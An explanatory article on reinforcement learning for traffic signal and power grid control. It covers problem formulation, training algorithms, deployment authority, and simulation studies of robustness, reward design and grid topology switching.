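# Reinforcement learning in traffic and energy control: continuous adaptation and safety in live infrastructure

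## How learned controllers fit into traffic and energy systems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. Researchers have trained policies to time traffic signals, set highway speed limits, reconfigure power grids and run cooling plants. Most of this work has stayed in simulators, but a small part has reached equipment in daily use.

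Traffic and energy systems already have controllers. A learned policy has to replace one of them, run on top of it, or advise the people who operate it, so it helps to know what is there first.

### What already runs the signals, the grid and the plant

The simplest traffic signals use pre-timed (or fixed-time) control, in which engineers set the length of every green, yellow and red interval in advance. The US Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* recommends this for closely spaced downtown intersections where traffic is much the same from day to day. A pre-timed signal needs no detectors, so detector failures don't affect it, but it can't respond to an unplanned surge in traffic.

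Actuated signals add detectors, typically wire loops in the pavement or cameras. Each phase (a group of movements that get a green light together) begins with a minimum green. The same handbook gives typical values of 10 to 15 seconds for the through lanes of a major road with a speed limit above 40 mph, and 2 to 10 seconds for a local street. After the minimum, each arriving vehicle extends the green. The phase ends when no vehicle has arrived for a set time or when the green reaches a maximum, which limits the wait for drivers on the other approaches. The maximum also ends the green when a faulty detector reports a car continuously. Semi-actuated signals have detectors only on the minor movements and keep the main road green when those detectors register no vehicles.

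Neither kind coordinates a whole district well when traffic shifts unpredictably. Some early systems stored a library of timing plans and used detector data to select among them. But a National Academies synthesis of adaptive systems points out that traffic may change again before the signals finish switching plans, and that the transitions themselves disrupt traffic. In response, engineers in Australia and the United Kingdom developed SCATS and SCOOT, which became the two most widely used adaptive systems. The original report on the British system, *SCOOT*, describes a central computer that analyses detector data and changes the timings in "frequent, small increments", choosing those it predicts will minimise congestion.

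The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025) reports that 36% of state highway districts and 21% of local agencies that operate signals used adaptive control in a 2023 survey. Of those, 86% of the districts and 55% of the local agencies had it at fewer than a quarter of their intersections. A learned controller that outperforms a fixed-time or ordinary actuated signal is therefore better than what most American drivers encounter, but that result doesn't show that it outperforms the best systems on sale. The size of any reported gain depends heavily on the baseline. The Federal Highway Administration's *Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, a page promoting these systems, puts the average improvement in travel time at more than 10%, and at 50% or more where the old timings were particularly outdated.

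Power grids divide the work differently. Automatic devices handle the fastest events. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and generators adjust their output to hold the frequency steady. Human operators oversee the grid from a control room. A supervisory control and data acquisition system (SCADA) collects measurements and sends commands to the equipment. An energy management system (EMS) uses the measurements to estimate the state of the whole grid, then runs what *Real-Time Grid Management* describes as a series of "what-if" studies. For each outage on a prepared list, the software calculates where voltages and flows would settle. It ranks the outages by severity, and the operators decide whether to act. Control rooms use these studies to check N-1 security, the requirement that the grid stay within its limits after the loss of any single component.

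Deciding how to act on this information is harder to automate than the calculation. Operators can switch lines, reconfigure substations, adjust voltage setpoints and change the output of generators, according to *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022), a paper by engineers at the Dutch and French grid operators and Delft University of Technology. Each action changes the options available afterwards, and operators often have little time. According to the paper, conventional EMS and SCADA tools mostly analyse single snapshots of the grid, so operators rely on their experience to plan over several hours.

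Standard practice in heating and cooling plants is to use written control rules. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes a widely used collection, which *Guideline 36-2021* extended to hot-water and chilled-water plants. Many of the rules adjust a setpoint, a target value that a simpler local controller maintains, by a method called trim and respond. Rooms and other equipment send requests, for instance for more air pressure in the ducts (ASHRAE, 2024). At regular intervals the controller moves the setpoint a little in the direction that saves energy, and it moves the setpoint the other way if enough requests have come in. In an invented example, the controller lowers the duct pressure target by 10 pascals every two minutes and adds 15 pascals for each request beyond the first two, so five requests produce a net rise of 35 pascals. In a separate addendum,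 ASHRAE (2024) tells designers to choose the number of requests to ignore for each application, because one fixed value suits many applications badly.

Such rules are easy to inspect, but they stay as the contractor programmed them. ACHR News' *Approaching Building Controls a Little Differently* argues that sequences set once and never updated leave energy savings on the table. (The article is making the case for an AI alternative.)

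### The decision problem in mathematical form

To apply reinforcement learning to any of these systems, engineers first write the task as a Markov decision process. Wei, Zheng and colleagues, in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, define it by five ingredients, which for a single intersection could look like this:

- The state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, such as the queue in each lane and which phase is green.
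- The action $a$ is what the controller does next, such as holding the current green or switching.
- The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$. Here it reflects how drivers arrive and move off.
- The reward $R$ scores the step, for example as minus the number of queued cars.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

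"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real sensors seldom provide enough information for this to hold. A loop in the pavement detects the cars that pass over it but misses the platoon of cars two blocks away, so designers have to decide how much information to give the policy and accept that it will lack some relevant information.

The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted return. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this objective in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*. If $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, the expected return is

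$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\,\right]$$

The expectation averages over any randomness in the starting state, the transitions, and the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ effectively sets how far ahead the controller plans. If a signal acts every 5 seconds and $\gamma = 0.9$, a queue 50 seconds from now counts about 35% as much as a queue now. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it counts about 90% as much.

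Cities want shorter journeys, but Wei and colleagues explain that travel time makes a poor reward, because many signal changes affect each journey and the result is known only long after any one of them. Designers therefore reward something they can measure straight away, such as queue length, waiting time, throughput or a weighted mixture. Small changes in the weights can produce dramatically different behaviour. The survey by Wei and colleagues cites proofs that minimising queue length is equivalent to minimising total travel time at one intersection, and that the same holds for "pressure", a variant of queue length, at several. The proofs assume idealised traffic, but they give designers a reason to prefer one simple quantity over a hand-tuned mixture.

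Designers also choose which actions a controller can take. Some signal controllers set the duration of the current phase or divide a fixed cycle among the phases. Others decide every few seconds, either whether to move to the next phase in a fixed order or which phase to run. Letting the controller pick any phase is the most flexible option, but it is unavailable where phases must follow a set sequence.

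### How training improves a policy

There are two broad families of method. Value-based methods estimate how good each action is and then pick the best. Their central quantity is the Q-value, $Q(s,a)$: the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, keeps a table of these values and corrects one entry after each step:

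$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

Suppose that in some state the table holds −39.5 for holding the green and −40 for switching. The policy therefore holds. On this occasion the controller switches anyway, as exploration, meaning that it tries an action it does not currently rate best in order to learn the effect. Six cars are queued at the next step, so the reward is −6, and the best value in the new state is −30. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the new entry for switching is

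$$-40 + 0.1\left[-6 + 0.9 \times (-30) - (-40)\right] = -39.3$$

The entry for switching is now better than −39.5, so the policy will switch the next time this state comes up. Without the exploratory action, that entry would have stayed at −40. On a live road, though, exploratory actions affect real drivers.

A table soon becomes unmanageable, since ten lanes, each with a queue of 0 to 20 cars, already give about 17 trillion states. The deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a value for every action. It trains on past steps drawn at random from a stored record, and a second, slowly updated copy of the network supplies the target values to keep learning stable. According to Wei and colleagues, most learned signal controllers use DQN. Because DQN needs a short list of discrete actions, it suits choosing whether to hold or switch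 a signal better than setting a water temperature to 7.3 degrees.

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy, a neural network that outputs a probability for each action or a probability distribution over a continuous quantity such as a temperature. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers it for those that turned out worse. Many versions train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected outcome. The policy network is then called the actor, and the combination is called an actor-critic method.

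Two algorithms of this kind come up repeatedly in traffic and energy work. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects a batch of experience with the current policy, improves the policy on it, and discards the batch. Its main feature is a cap on how much each round can gain from changing the policy. With the usual setting of 20%, if the old policy switched with probability 0.30 and switching went well, the training objective offers no further gain for pushing that probability above 0.36 in this round. The cap guards against one lucky batch wrecking a good policy. (It is a limit on the size of learning steps, and has nothing to do with whether the resulting actions are safe for the grid or the road.)

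Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old experience many times, so it usually needs fewer new interactions than PPO. It adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the policy keeps trying a range of actions during training instead of settling on one early. That makes SAC a common choice for continuous controls like valves, batteries and temperatures.

### How much authority, and how much learning

The safety of any learned controller depends more on what its output is connected to and whether it still changes while in service than on which algorithm trained it.

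The most cautious way to use a learned controller is to have it advise a human operator. Viebahn and colleagues describe an agent that proposes possible actions to the grid operator, who decides which to carry out. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, likewise presents machine learning as a source of insights and recommendations for control-room staff. How much protection this gives depends on whether the operator has time to evaluate the proposal, and that is least likely in emergencies, when help would be most welcome.

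A policy with more authority chooses setpoints, and existing equipment carries them out. Google's learned cooling controllers work this way. The learned speed-limit system on Interstate 24 near Nashville is loosely similar, with drivers acting as the local controller. A policy has the most authority under direct actuation, where its output itself ends a green light or opens a breaker.

Conventional adaptive signals already illustrate the tradeoff between adjusting a controller's settings and overriding it. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015) distinguishes systems that download new settings to the controller at the intersection from systems that override it. The first kind searches only near the current settings. For example, if a phase now gets 15 seconds, the system might consider 10 to 20. This avoids disruptive transitions and overreaction to brief anomalies, and the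 local controller can still cut a green short when no cars come. The overriding kind can consider many more options and respond within seconds, but it has fewer safeguards against bad decisions, although it typically still enforces minimum and maximum phase lengths.

The second question, about whether and how the policy learns in service, also has three answers. A frozen policy keeps the same parameters throughout its service. With periodic retraining, engineers replace the policy at intervals with one trained on newer operating data, and can test each version before it takes over. With online learning, the policy updates continuously as it operates the live system, so the version in control next month may be untested.

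The word "adaptive" blurs this distinction because it usually means that a controller reacts to current conditions, which a frozen policy also does. A frozen signal policy gives a longer green to a queue of twelve cars than to a queue of three because its fixed rule maps those two observations to different actions. A policy with a memory of recent observations can also respond differently to the same queue at different times without any change to its parameters. Older traffic systems don't learn in this sense either. SCOOT changes signal timings throughout the day, but it does so using a procedure that engineers wrote. The glossary of the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* defines adaptive control as an advanced system "that does not operate with time-of-day plans."

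Researchers sometimes describe reinforcement learning as taking place on live infrastructure when the controllers were trained in simulation. Wei and colleagues write that reinforcement learning, unlike the static models of traditional traffic engineering, learns "through trial-and-error in the real environment", but all 21 representative methods in their comparison table used a simulator. In power systems, Su and colleagues report that training in a real environment is rare and found mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management. It is therefore safer to assume that a learned controller described as adaptive runs a fixed policy trained in simulation.

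### Why engineers want learned control, and the main alternative

The strongest reason to use learned controllers is the number of interacting choices. Viebahn and colleagues describe a 110-kilovolt network in the north of the Netherlands, where a rapid increase in solar parks threatens to overload the lines. Operators can relieve a line by reconfiguring substations, which changes the paths the current takes. With only seven controllable substations, there are about 200 valid ways to reconfigure one, about 15,000 ways to reconfigure two and about 600,000 ways to reconfigure three. At one second per power-flow calculation, checking all the three-substation options takes about a week, and the results apply to only one moment of a day in which sunshine and demand keep changing. In a simulated day, a controller that picked the best single change at each moment reduced the overloads but didn't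 eliminate them. A simple reinforcement learning agent eliminated them by reconfiguring two or three substations. This is one day on a small part of one grid, but it shows the value of looking ahead, which exhaustive search is too slow to do.

A trained network can also produce an action almost immediately because the heavy computation was done during training. This speed is attractive in power grid control, where *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) describes applications ranging from frequency regulation to demand management, each with its own timescale and safety requirements.

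Traditional signal-timing formulas rely on assumptions about traffic, such as that cars arrive at a uniform rate over several minutes. Wei and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can do without such assumptions because it learns from observed outcomes. This is only partly true of a policy trained in simulation, because the simulator is itself built on assumptions about how drivers behave. Those assumptions may be more realistic, but they can still be wrong.

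A frozen policy can handle changes in demand that resemble situations in its training data. Changing demand is therefore a weaker reason for wanting a controller that learns than it seems, although it is the reason people give most often. There is a case for retraining only when the system itself changes, as with a new housing estate, a worn-out pump or a rebuilt substation. Retraining continuously on live equipment needs a stronger argument still.

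The main alternative is model predictive control. It uses an explicit mathematical model of the system and solves a fresh planning problem at every step. Starting from the current state $x_0$, it looks for the sequence of actions $u_0, \dots, u_{H-1}$ that minimises total cost over the next $H$ steps:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} c(x_k, u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \quad x_k \in X, \quad u_k \in U$$

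The function $c$ is the cost, such as energy use, $f$ is the model's prediction of the next state, and $X$ and $U$ contain the permitted states and actions. The controller carries out only the first action, then measures the system again and repeats the calculation. Some adaptive traffic signals already work similarly, using what is called rolling-horizon optimisation. In an example from the National Academies, the system evaluates hundreds of options for the next 60 seconds, implements the first 5 seconds of the best one, and starts again.

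Model predictive control has several advantages for infrastructure. It treats limits on temperature, voltage or waiting time as explicit constraints, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning includes them only as penalties in the reward. If a pump is out for maintenance, an engineer can change the model the same day, while a learned policy may need retraining. The controller also remeasures the system frequently, which corrects for modest errors in the model.

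Conventional model-based control requires someone to build and maintain the model, and the computer has to solve the problem before the next action is due. This is often manageable for a cooling plant with a handful of continuous settings and minutes between decisions. It is much harder for grid reconfiguration. Viebahn and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no existing power-flow optimiser could find the best configuration over a period of time fast enough for real-time use. The two approaches also combine well. For instance, a learned policy can propose a few promising actions, and a conventional model can check them before any are carried out.

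## Traffic signals: what simulation studies show

Researchers train signal controllers in simulators mainly because training requires so many hours of traffic. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained a policy for one junction on 5,000 simulated hours. On a real street, this would take almost seven months of round-the-clock operation, and the policy's early mistakes would delay real drivers. Most of the studies below use SUMO, an open-source simulator that models each vehicle individually and lets other software read the traffic and set the signals.

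### States, actions and rewards at a junction

Studies differ widely in what they assume a controller can measure. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) reviewed several well-known designs, including one that used only the stopped queue in each lane and another that used only the waiting time of the first car. The assumed detection range ran from 50 metres to the full length of the road. Kwesiga and colleagues use the number of vehicles in each lane and the time each current phase has been green, and assume that connected cars or video cameras supply perfect counts. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) describes a controller designed for Kuwait that uses aggregate counts from fixed road sensors, because that is the data the traffic authorities there have.

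The actions have to fit the way real signals work. A standard American junction has eight phases, arranged in two "rings" of four. One phase from each ring runs at a time, and a "barrier" separates the main street's phases from the cross street's. That leaves eight compatible pairs, such as the two opposing through movements on the main street. The policy in the study by Kwesiga and colleagues picks one of these pairs after the software uses "action masking" to remove any that the minimum green times or the barrier rule out at that moment. Alsaqabi's policy instead sets how long each green lasts.

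Most rewards are based on queue length, delay or pressure. Pressure is the queue on the lanes entering a junction minus the queue on the lanes leaving it. If twelve cars are waiting to enter a road that already has ten queued at its far end, the pressure is two, and a green light would mostly move cars from one queue to the back of another.

### The car on the side street

A reward that looks reasonable can produce a controller that no city would accept. Suppose one car waits on a side street while the main road carries 0.3 vehicles a second. The reward is minus the number of queued cars, counted each second and summed, so each second a car waits adds a penalty of one vehicle-second.

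Serving the side street stops the main road for 12 seconds. In that time 3.6 cars arrive on average, and each waits about 6 seconds for the green to return:

$$0.3 \times 12 \times \frac{12}{2} = 21.6 \text{ vehicle-seconds}$$

If the main road then releases one car a second, the queue takes about 5 more seconds to clear, which adds 9 vehicle-seconds. The side-street car also waits for perhaps 4 seconds while the main road's signal changes to red. The total is about 35 vehicle-seconds.

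Each second the car waits adds one vehicle-second of delay. A controller that looks 20 seconds ahead therefore compares 20 vehicle-seconds for leaving the car waiting with 35 for serving it, and holds the main green. A second later the comparison has not changed, because the reward counts a queued car the same whether it has waited five seconds or five minutes. Unless other cars join it, the car never gets a green. A controller that looks 60 seconds ahead compares 60 with 35 and serves the car at once.

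Discounting can also make a controller leave a car waiting forever. With one decision per second and $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty for never serving the car is $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ discounted vehicle-seconds, while the penalty for serving it is about 15, so the controller leaves it waiting. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the penalties are 50 and about 29, so the controller serves it. Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, used 0.98 and one-second decisions for LemgoRL, their simulation of a junction in the German town of Lemgo.

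A longer horizon only moves the threshold, though. If the main road carries 0.6 vehicles a second, serving the car causes about 112 vehicle-seconds of queueing, and even the controller with a 60-second horizon keeps the car waiting. That choice is correct under the reward, which measures total queueing, because one stranded driver adds little to the total.

One remedy is to change the reward. Müller and colleagues penalize the waiting time of the first vehicle in each lane, so the penalty grows every second that vehicle waits. How long the driver waits depends on the weight of the penalty and on the traffic.

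A maximum-wait rule is more direct. Once a car has waited, say, 60 seconds, the software removes "hold the main green" from the list of permitted actions, whatever the reward. In the example, this adds about 31 vehicle-seconds of delay on the main road, at most once a minute. That averages less than 2 seconds for each of the 18 cars that pass in a minute.

The wording of such a rule matters. In *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Sabatelli (2022) set a minimum and maximum time for each phase and mask any action that would break these limits. But when trained without further rules, their controller sometimes ended the main road's green, held every approach at red for the required six seconds or so, and then gave the main road green again because new cars had arrived there. A maximum green time permits this, even though the side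 street gets no green. They blocked the pattern with a second, hand-written mask, after which training was more stable but traffic performance was slightly worse.

### One agent or many

A district's traffic signals can be controlled by one policy or several. If one policy sets nine junctions at once, and each can lengthen, shorten or keep its current split of green time, there are $3^9 = 19{,}683$ joint actions. In *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Li, Zeng and Yu (2025) reduce this to $3 \times 9 = 27$ by having a single agent choose one junction to adjust at each step, so it can't retime several junctions in the same step. They argue that one agent is the natural design because cities already run their signals from one control centre.

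Most researchers train one agent per junction. This scales easily, but each agent's surroundings keep changing as its neighbours learn, which can destabilise training. Many designs therefore add coordination between agents.

Ault and Sharon built a benchmark called RESCO to compare such designs on equal terms. They took two SUMO models of German cities, Cologne and Ingolstadt, with real road layouts and calibrated demand, and cut out a single junction, a corridor and a congested region from each. Two of the four methods they tested, MPLight and FMA2C, had been claimed to achieve state-of-the-art results. MPLight shares one pressure-based policy among all junctions, and FMA2C has regional managers that set goals for the agents below them. The other two, independent DQN and independent PPO, train a separate agent at each junction with no coordination.

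On synthetic grids like those in the original papers, the coordinated methods did well. FMA2C beat independent DQN by 44%. On the city models the order was largely reversed, as the average delays in seconds per vehicle show:

| Scenario | Independent DQN | Independent PPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, one junction | 21.5 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 31.2 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
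| Ingolstadt, region | 59.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 |
| Cologne, one junction | 26.1 | 55.1 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Cologne, corridor | 24.0 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.4 |
| Cologne, region | 22.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

These figures come from each method's best training episode, so they overstate how well unstable methods perform. MPLight's delay in the Ingolstadt region later rose above 200 seconds, and independent PPO failed to converge in two of the six scenarios. Over the last ten episodes of training, independent DQN performed best in every scenario except the Cologne region. Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight did worse because it shared one policy among junctions with very different layouts. They also kept each method's settings constant across scenarios, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

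The results are from 2021, so they don't rank today's methods, but they do show that success on a regular grid is poor evidence of success on a real street network. RESCO's only baselines were fixed timing and two simple rules that respond to queues, so it didn't test against actuated control. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison on a calibrated model of a corridor in Coral Gables, Florida. Its agents, one per junction, cut delay by 4.9% to 19.9%, depending on the time of day.

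### Stronger baselines and unfamiliar demand

In Alsaqabi's study, the learned controller had 46% less delay than fixed timing and 34% less than actuated control. If delay under fixed timing is 100, it is 54 under the learned controller and about 82 under actuated control. So a city could get roughly 18 of the 46 points of reduction by installing ordinary detectors and conventional control logic.

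Kwesiga and colleagues set a harder test by using commercial software to optimise the actuated timings separately for each demand pattern, which few real junctions have. They then trained two policies, one on a single pattern of origins and destinations (A) and the other on three (A, B and C).

On pattern A, both policies reduced average delay on all eight movements compared with actuated control, by 11% to 32% depending on the movement. The second policy performed almost as well as the first here, despite its wider training.

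They also tested both policies on patterns that neither had trained on. Pattern D was the least like A, with a dissimilarity of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under D, the policy trained only on A did worse than actuated control on the eastbound through and left-turn movements, where demand had changed most. The policy trained on three patterns still beat actuated control on most movements. Under pattern E, which was much closer to A (0.22), the two policies performed about equally, and both beat actuated control on most movements.

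This is good evidence for training on varied demand before deployment. It also supports the earlier point about frozen policies, since the second policy handled most of the unfamiliar traffic without learning after deployment.

The paper's abstract describes the second policy as "consistently outperforming" actuated control, which is a little too strong. Under pattern D, the policy showed a mild version of the side-street problem, with slightly longer delays than actuated control for the northbound and southbound left turns, which carried only 60 vehicles an hour. Kwesiga and colleagues explain that a reward based on total delay can give low-volume movements less priority.

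The junction is hypothetical and has no right turns, and its drivers follow SUMO's default, uncalibrated behaviour. Kwesiga and colleagues tested demand between 50% and 105% of capacity, because outside that range minimum or maximum green times determine most of the signal timing. The 11–32% gain therefore applies to busy hours, and a whole-day average would probably be smaller.

### Moving a policy to a different simulator

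Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, measured what happens when the world differs from the training simulator. They trained policies in one simulator, CityFlow, and deployed them in SUMO, which played the part of the real street. They first calibrated the two so that travel times agreed to within about 19 seconds. Then they introduced one kind of difference at a time on ten road networks from five real locations:

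- In the observation gap, detectors are noisy, broken or short-sighted.
- In the action gap, the signal carries out commands late or refuses some of them.
- In the transition gap, vehicles move differently, for instance because of rain or snow.
- In the reward gap, the city's real objective differs from the one used in training.

All four worsened the policies' performance, and delayed actions worsened it the most. Some signals show drivers a countdown before they change, so a command takes effect only when the countdown ends. Al Rafi and colleagues tested delays of 20 to 60 seconds with a decision every 10 seconds. On a road carrying 0.3 vehicles a second, 12 more cars arrive during a 40-second delay, so the queue has changed by the time the controller's command takes effect.

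The delay problem was also the most fixable. Two methods removed most of the loss by predicting the traffic at the moment a command would take effect, even when the real delay was three times what they assumed. Training with the delay but without this prediction helped far less. Refused commands could also be fixed, partly by masking phase changes that the signal would reject.

Al Rafi and colleagues tested 18 mitigation methods. Outside the action gap, none of them helped on every network and setting, and some did worse than leaving the policy unchanged. An engineer therefore can't assume that a standard robustness technique will help at a particular junction.

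Real junctions may be harder to control than the benchmark's, which are simulated in SUMO. The benchmark introduces most differences one at a time, whereas a real junction could have a broken detector, a delayed signal and heavy rain at once. Each result also comes from a single random seed.

Broken detectors are common. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loop detectors in which 25% reported no data and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average. A dead detector often outputs zero, the same reading a controller receives from an empty lane.

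In *Sim2Signal*, random lane failures caused the smallest median loss of any sensing fault. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, got much worse results when they disabled the sensors on whole approaches. With the western and eastern sensors both out, two learned controllers and a conventional max-pressure controller all had longer travel times than fixed timing on all five traffic data sets from Jinan and Hangzhou. In one Jinan data set, the average travel time was 428 seconds with fixed timing and between 699 and 1,060 seconds with the other three controllers.

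The difference probably arises because scattered failures leave some working detectors on most approaches, while an approach with no working detectors can look permanently empty. Max-pressure control failed just as badly, so the weakness comes from relying on detectors and isn't specific to learning. Li, Liu and colleagues also built a module that estimates the missing readings from the working sensors. With it, the responsive controllers beat fixed timing in 9 of the 15 cases. That is an improvement, but there is still a strong argument for switching to fixed timing when half the sensors fail.

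### Real controllers with simulated traffic

Simulators usually change the lights as soon as the policy selects a change, but the controller in a roadside cabinet has its own timing logic. *Microscopic modeling of traffic signal operations* compares simulated controllers with real hardware and reports similar results for pre-timed and isolated actuated signals, but significantly different behaviour for more advanced functions such as the transition between timing plans.

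Hardware-in-the-loop testing addresses this by connecting a real signal controller to simulated traffic. *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) describes how Minnesota's transport department used it for max-pressure control. Learned policies are harder to connect because they send a new command every few seconds, while commercial controllers are designed to run a timing plan.

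Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, built software at Vanderbilt University that translates three kinds of action (choose a phase pair, hold or advance, and set a green duration) into standard messages for a commercial controller. It first checks the requested pair against a table of conflicts. It drops any new command while a phase change is under way, and if the expected lights don't appear in time, it stops sending commands until an external program or operator triggers a recovery. The software itself adds about a millisecond of delay on average.

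(The conflict table printed in the paper has its labels the wrong way round. It marks as conflicting exactly the eight pairs that Kwesiga and colleagues list as compatible. Signal cabinets contain separate hardware that blocks conflicting greens, partly because mistakes like this are easy to make.)

Li, Liu and colleagues moved closer to field deployment by running a control algorithm for 9.16 hours on live data from four roadside radars and passing its recommendations to a commercial controller. The system produced a decision in 99.79% of the one-second cycles and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. They timed the module that handles missing readings separately, at about 28 milliseconds per cycle, so the 9.16-hour run doesn't show how well that module works in continuous use.

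Both 2026 tests establish that the plumbing works and is fast enough. Neither measured whether drivers waited less, which takes a field trial.

### Pedestrians and crashes

Many simulation studies include only motor vehicles, and Alsaqabi's includes only identical passenger cars. For LemgoRL, however, Müller and colleagues counted the cars, trucks, buses, cyclists and pedestrians using a real junction during an afternoon rush hour and reproduced that traffic in SUMO. Traffic engineers also programmed a separate logic unit for LemgoRL that blocks any unsafe phase change, such as one that would leave pedestrians too little time to cross.

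The reward counted pedestrian waiting time at a quarter of the weight of vehicle waiting time. The learned policy cut the average pedestrian wait from 16.2 seconds under fixed timing to 2.0 seconds, and the average vehicle wait from 96.1 seconds to 37.9. Part of the pedestrian gain is due to the choice of baselines, none of which took pedestrians into account. Müller and colleagues note that most signals are actuated, but they didn't test an actuated baseline. The junction's existing sensors couldn't supply the policy's inputs, so a real installation would need extra cameras or radar.

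Waiting time is at best indirect evidence about safety. A direct study would have to count crashes, which are too rare to measure in a short trial and largely absent from simulators. SUMO's standard driver model, for example, comes from research on "collision free" vehicle dynamics. Researchers therefore count near misses instead. They often identify them by time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

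In one version of the reward gap, Al Rafi and colleagues scored policies mainly on the number of conflicts with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, which the training simulator couldn't calculate. Policies trained on ordinary traffic measures did worse than a policy trained directly on the safety objective, so an efficient policy isn't necessarily the safest one available, even among simulated drivers. The conflict count covers only vehicles and depends on how the simulated drivers keep their distance. It might not change at all if a timing pattern led impatient people to run a late yellow or step into the road on red.

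## Power grids: what simulation studies show

Simulation suits power grids better than traffic because currents obey known physical laws, while traffic simulators rely on assumptions about how drivers behave. Grid operators already use load-flow simulators routinely. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* that these fast, reliable simulators make it possible to use reinforcement learning. The studies still depend on synthetic weather and demand, simplified rules for what operators can do, and the researchers' choice of which faults to simulate.

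### Rerouting power, changing generation and holding voltage

Most of this research concerns three tasks. The first, topology control, changes how the grid is connected. Lines, generators and loads meet at substations, where each attaches to a metal bar called a busbar. If operators divide this equipment between two busbars, the substation works as two separate junctions instead of one, and the current has to take other routes. Operators can also switch a whole line on or off, and both kinds of switching cost almost nothing.

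Redispatch lowers the output of one power station and raises that of another. It costs much more than switching because the grid operator has to compensate the plants' owners. Curtailment, the equivalent for wind and solar farms, holds their output below what the weather would allow. Voltage control keeps the voltage throughout the grid close to its design value, for example by changing generators' voltage setpoints.

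The main purpose of topology control and redispatch is to keep power lines within their thermal limits. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags towards the ground. If it disconnects, its power shifts to other lines and may overload them too.

An invented example shows how one switching action can help. Two generators at a substation produce 160 and 140 megawatts (MW) for a city. Two lines run from the substation to the city, each with a limit of 180 MW, but the second has twice the impedance (opposition to current) of the first. With everything on one busbar, the power divides in inverse proportion to impedance, so the flows on the two lines are

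$$300 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 200 \text{ MW} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 300 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 100 \text{ MW}$$

The first line is at 111% of its limit, while the second is at 56%. The operator now connects the larger generator and the first line to one busbar, and the smaller generator and the second line to the other. Each line can then carry only the output of its own generator, so the flows become 160 and 140 MW, or 89% and 78% of the limit. No generator changes its output, whereas redispatch would have required the two generators to produce 30 MW less, with a plant in the city making up the difference.

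However, the split makes each generator depend on a single line, so a fault on either line disconnects a generator. With one busbar, both generators would still have a path to the city after such a fault, although 300 MW is far too much for either line alone.

### Why the number of actions explodes

Operators could distribute those four pieces of equipment over two busbars in eight different ways, but three of them leave a generator without a line. For a substation with $n$ connected elements, of which $m$ are not lines, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, give the number of usable configurations as

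$$2^{\,n-1} - \left(2^{\,m} - 1\right)$$

For the example, this is $8 - 3 = 5$. A substation with four lines, two generators and a load has 57, and one with 17 elements, mostly lines, has about 65,000.

The number of possible actions depends more on the busiest substations than on the size of the grid. In the standard test grids that van der Sar and colleagues list, the number of single-substation actions rises from 178 with 14 substations to 66,810 with 36, but only to 72,957 with 118. In *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues found that one substation accounted for more than 97.9% of the actions on the 36-substation grid.

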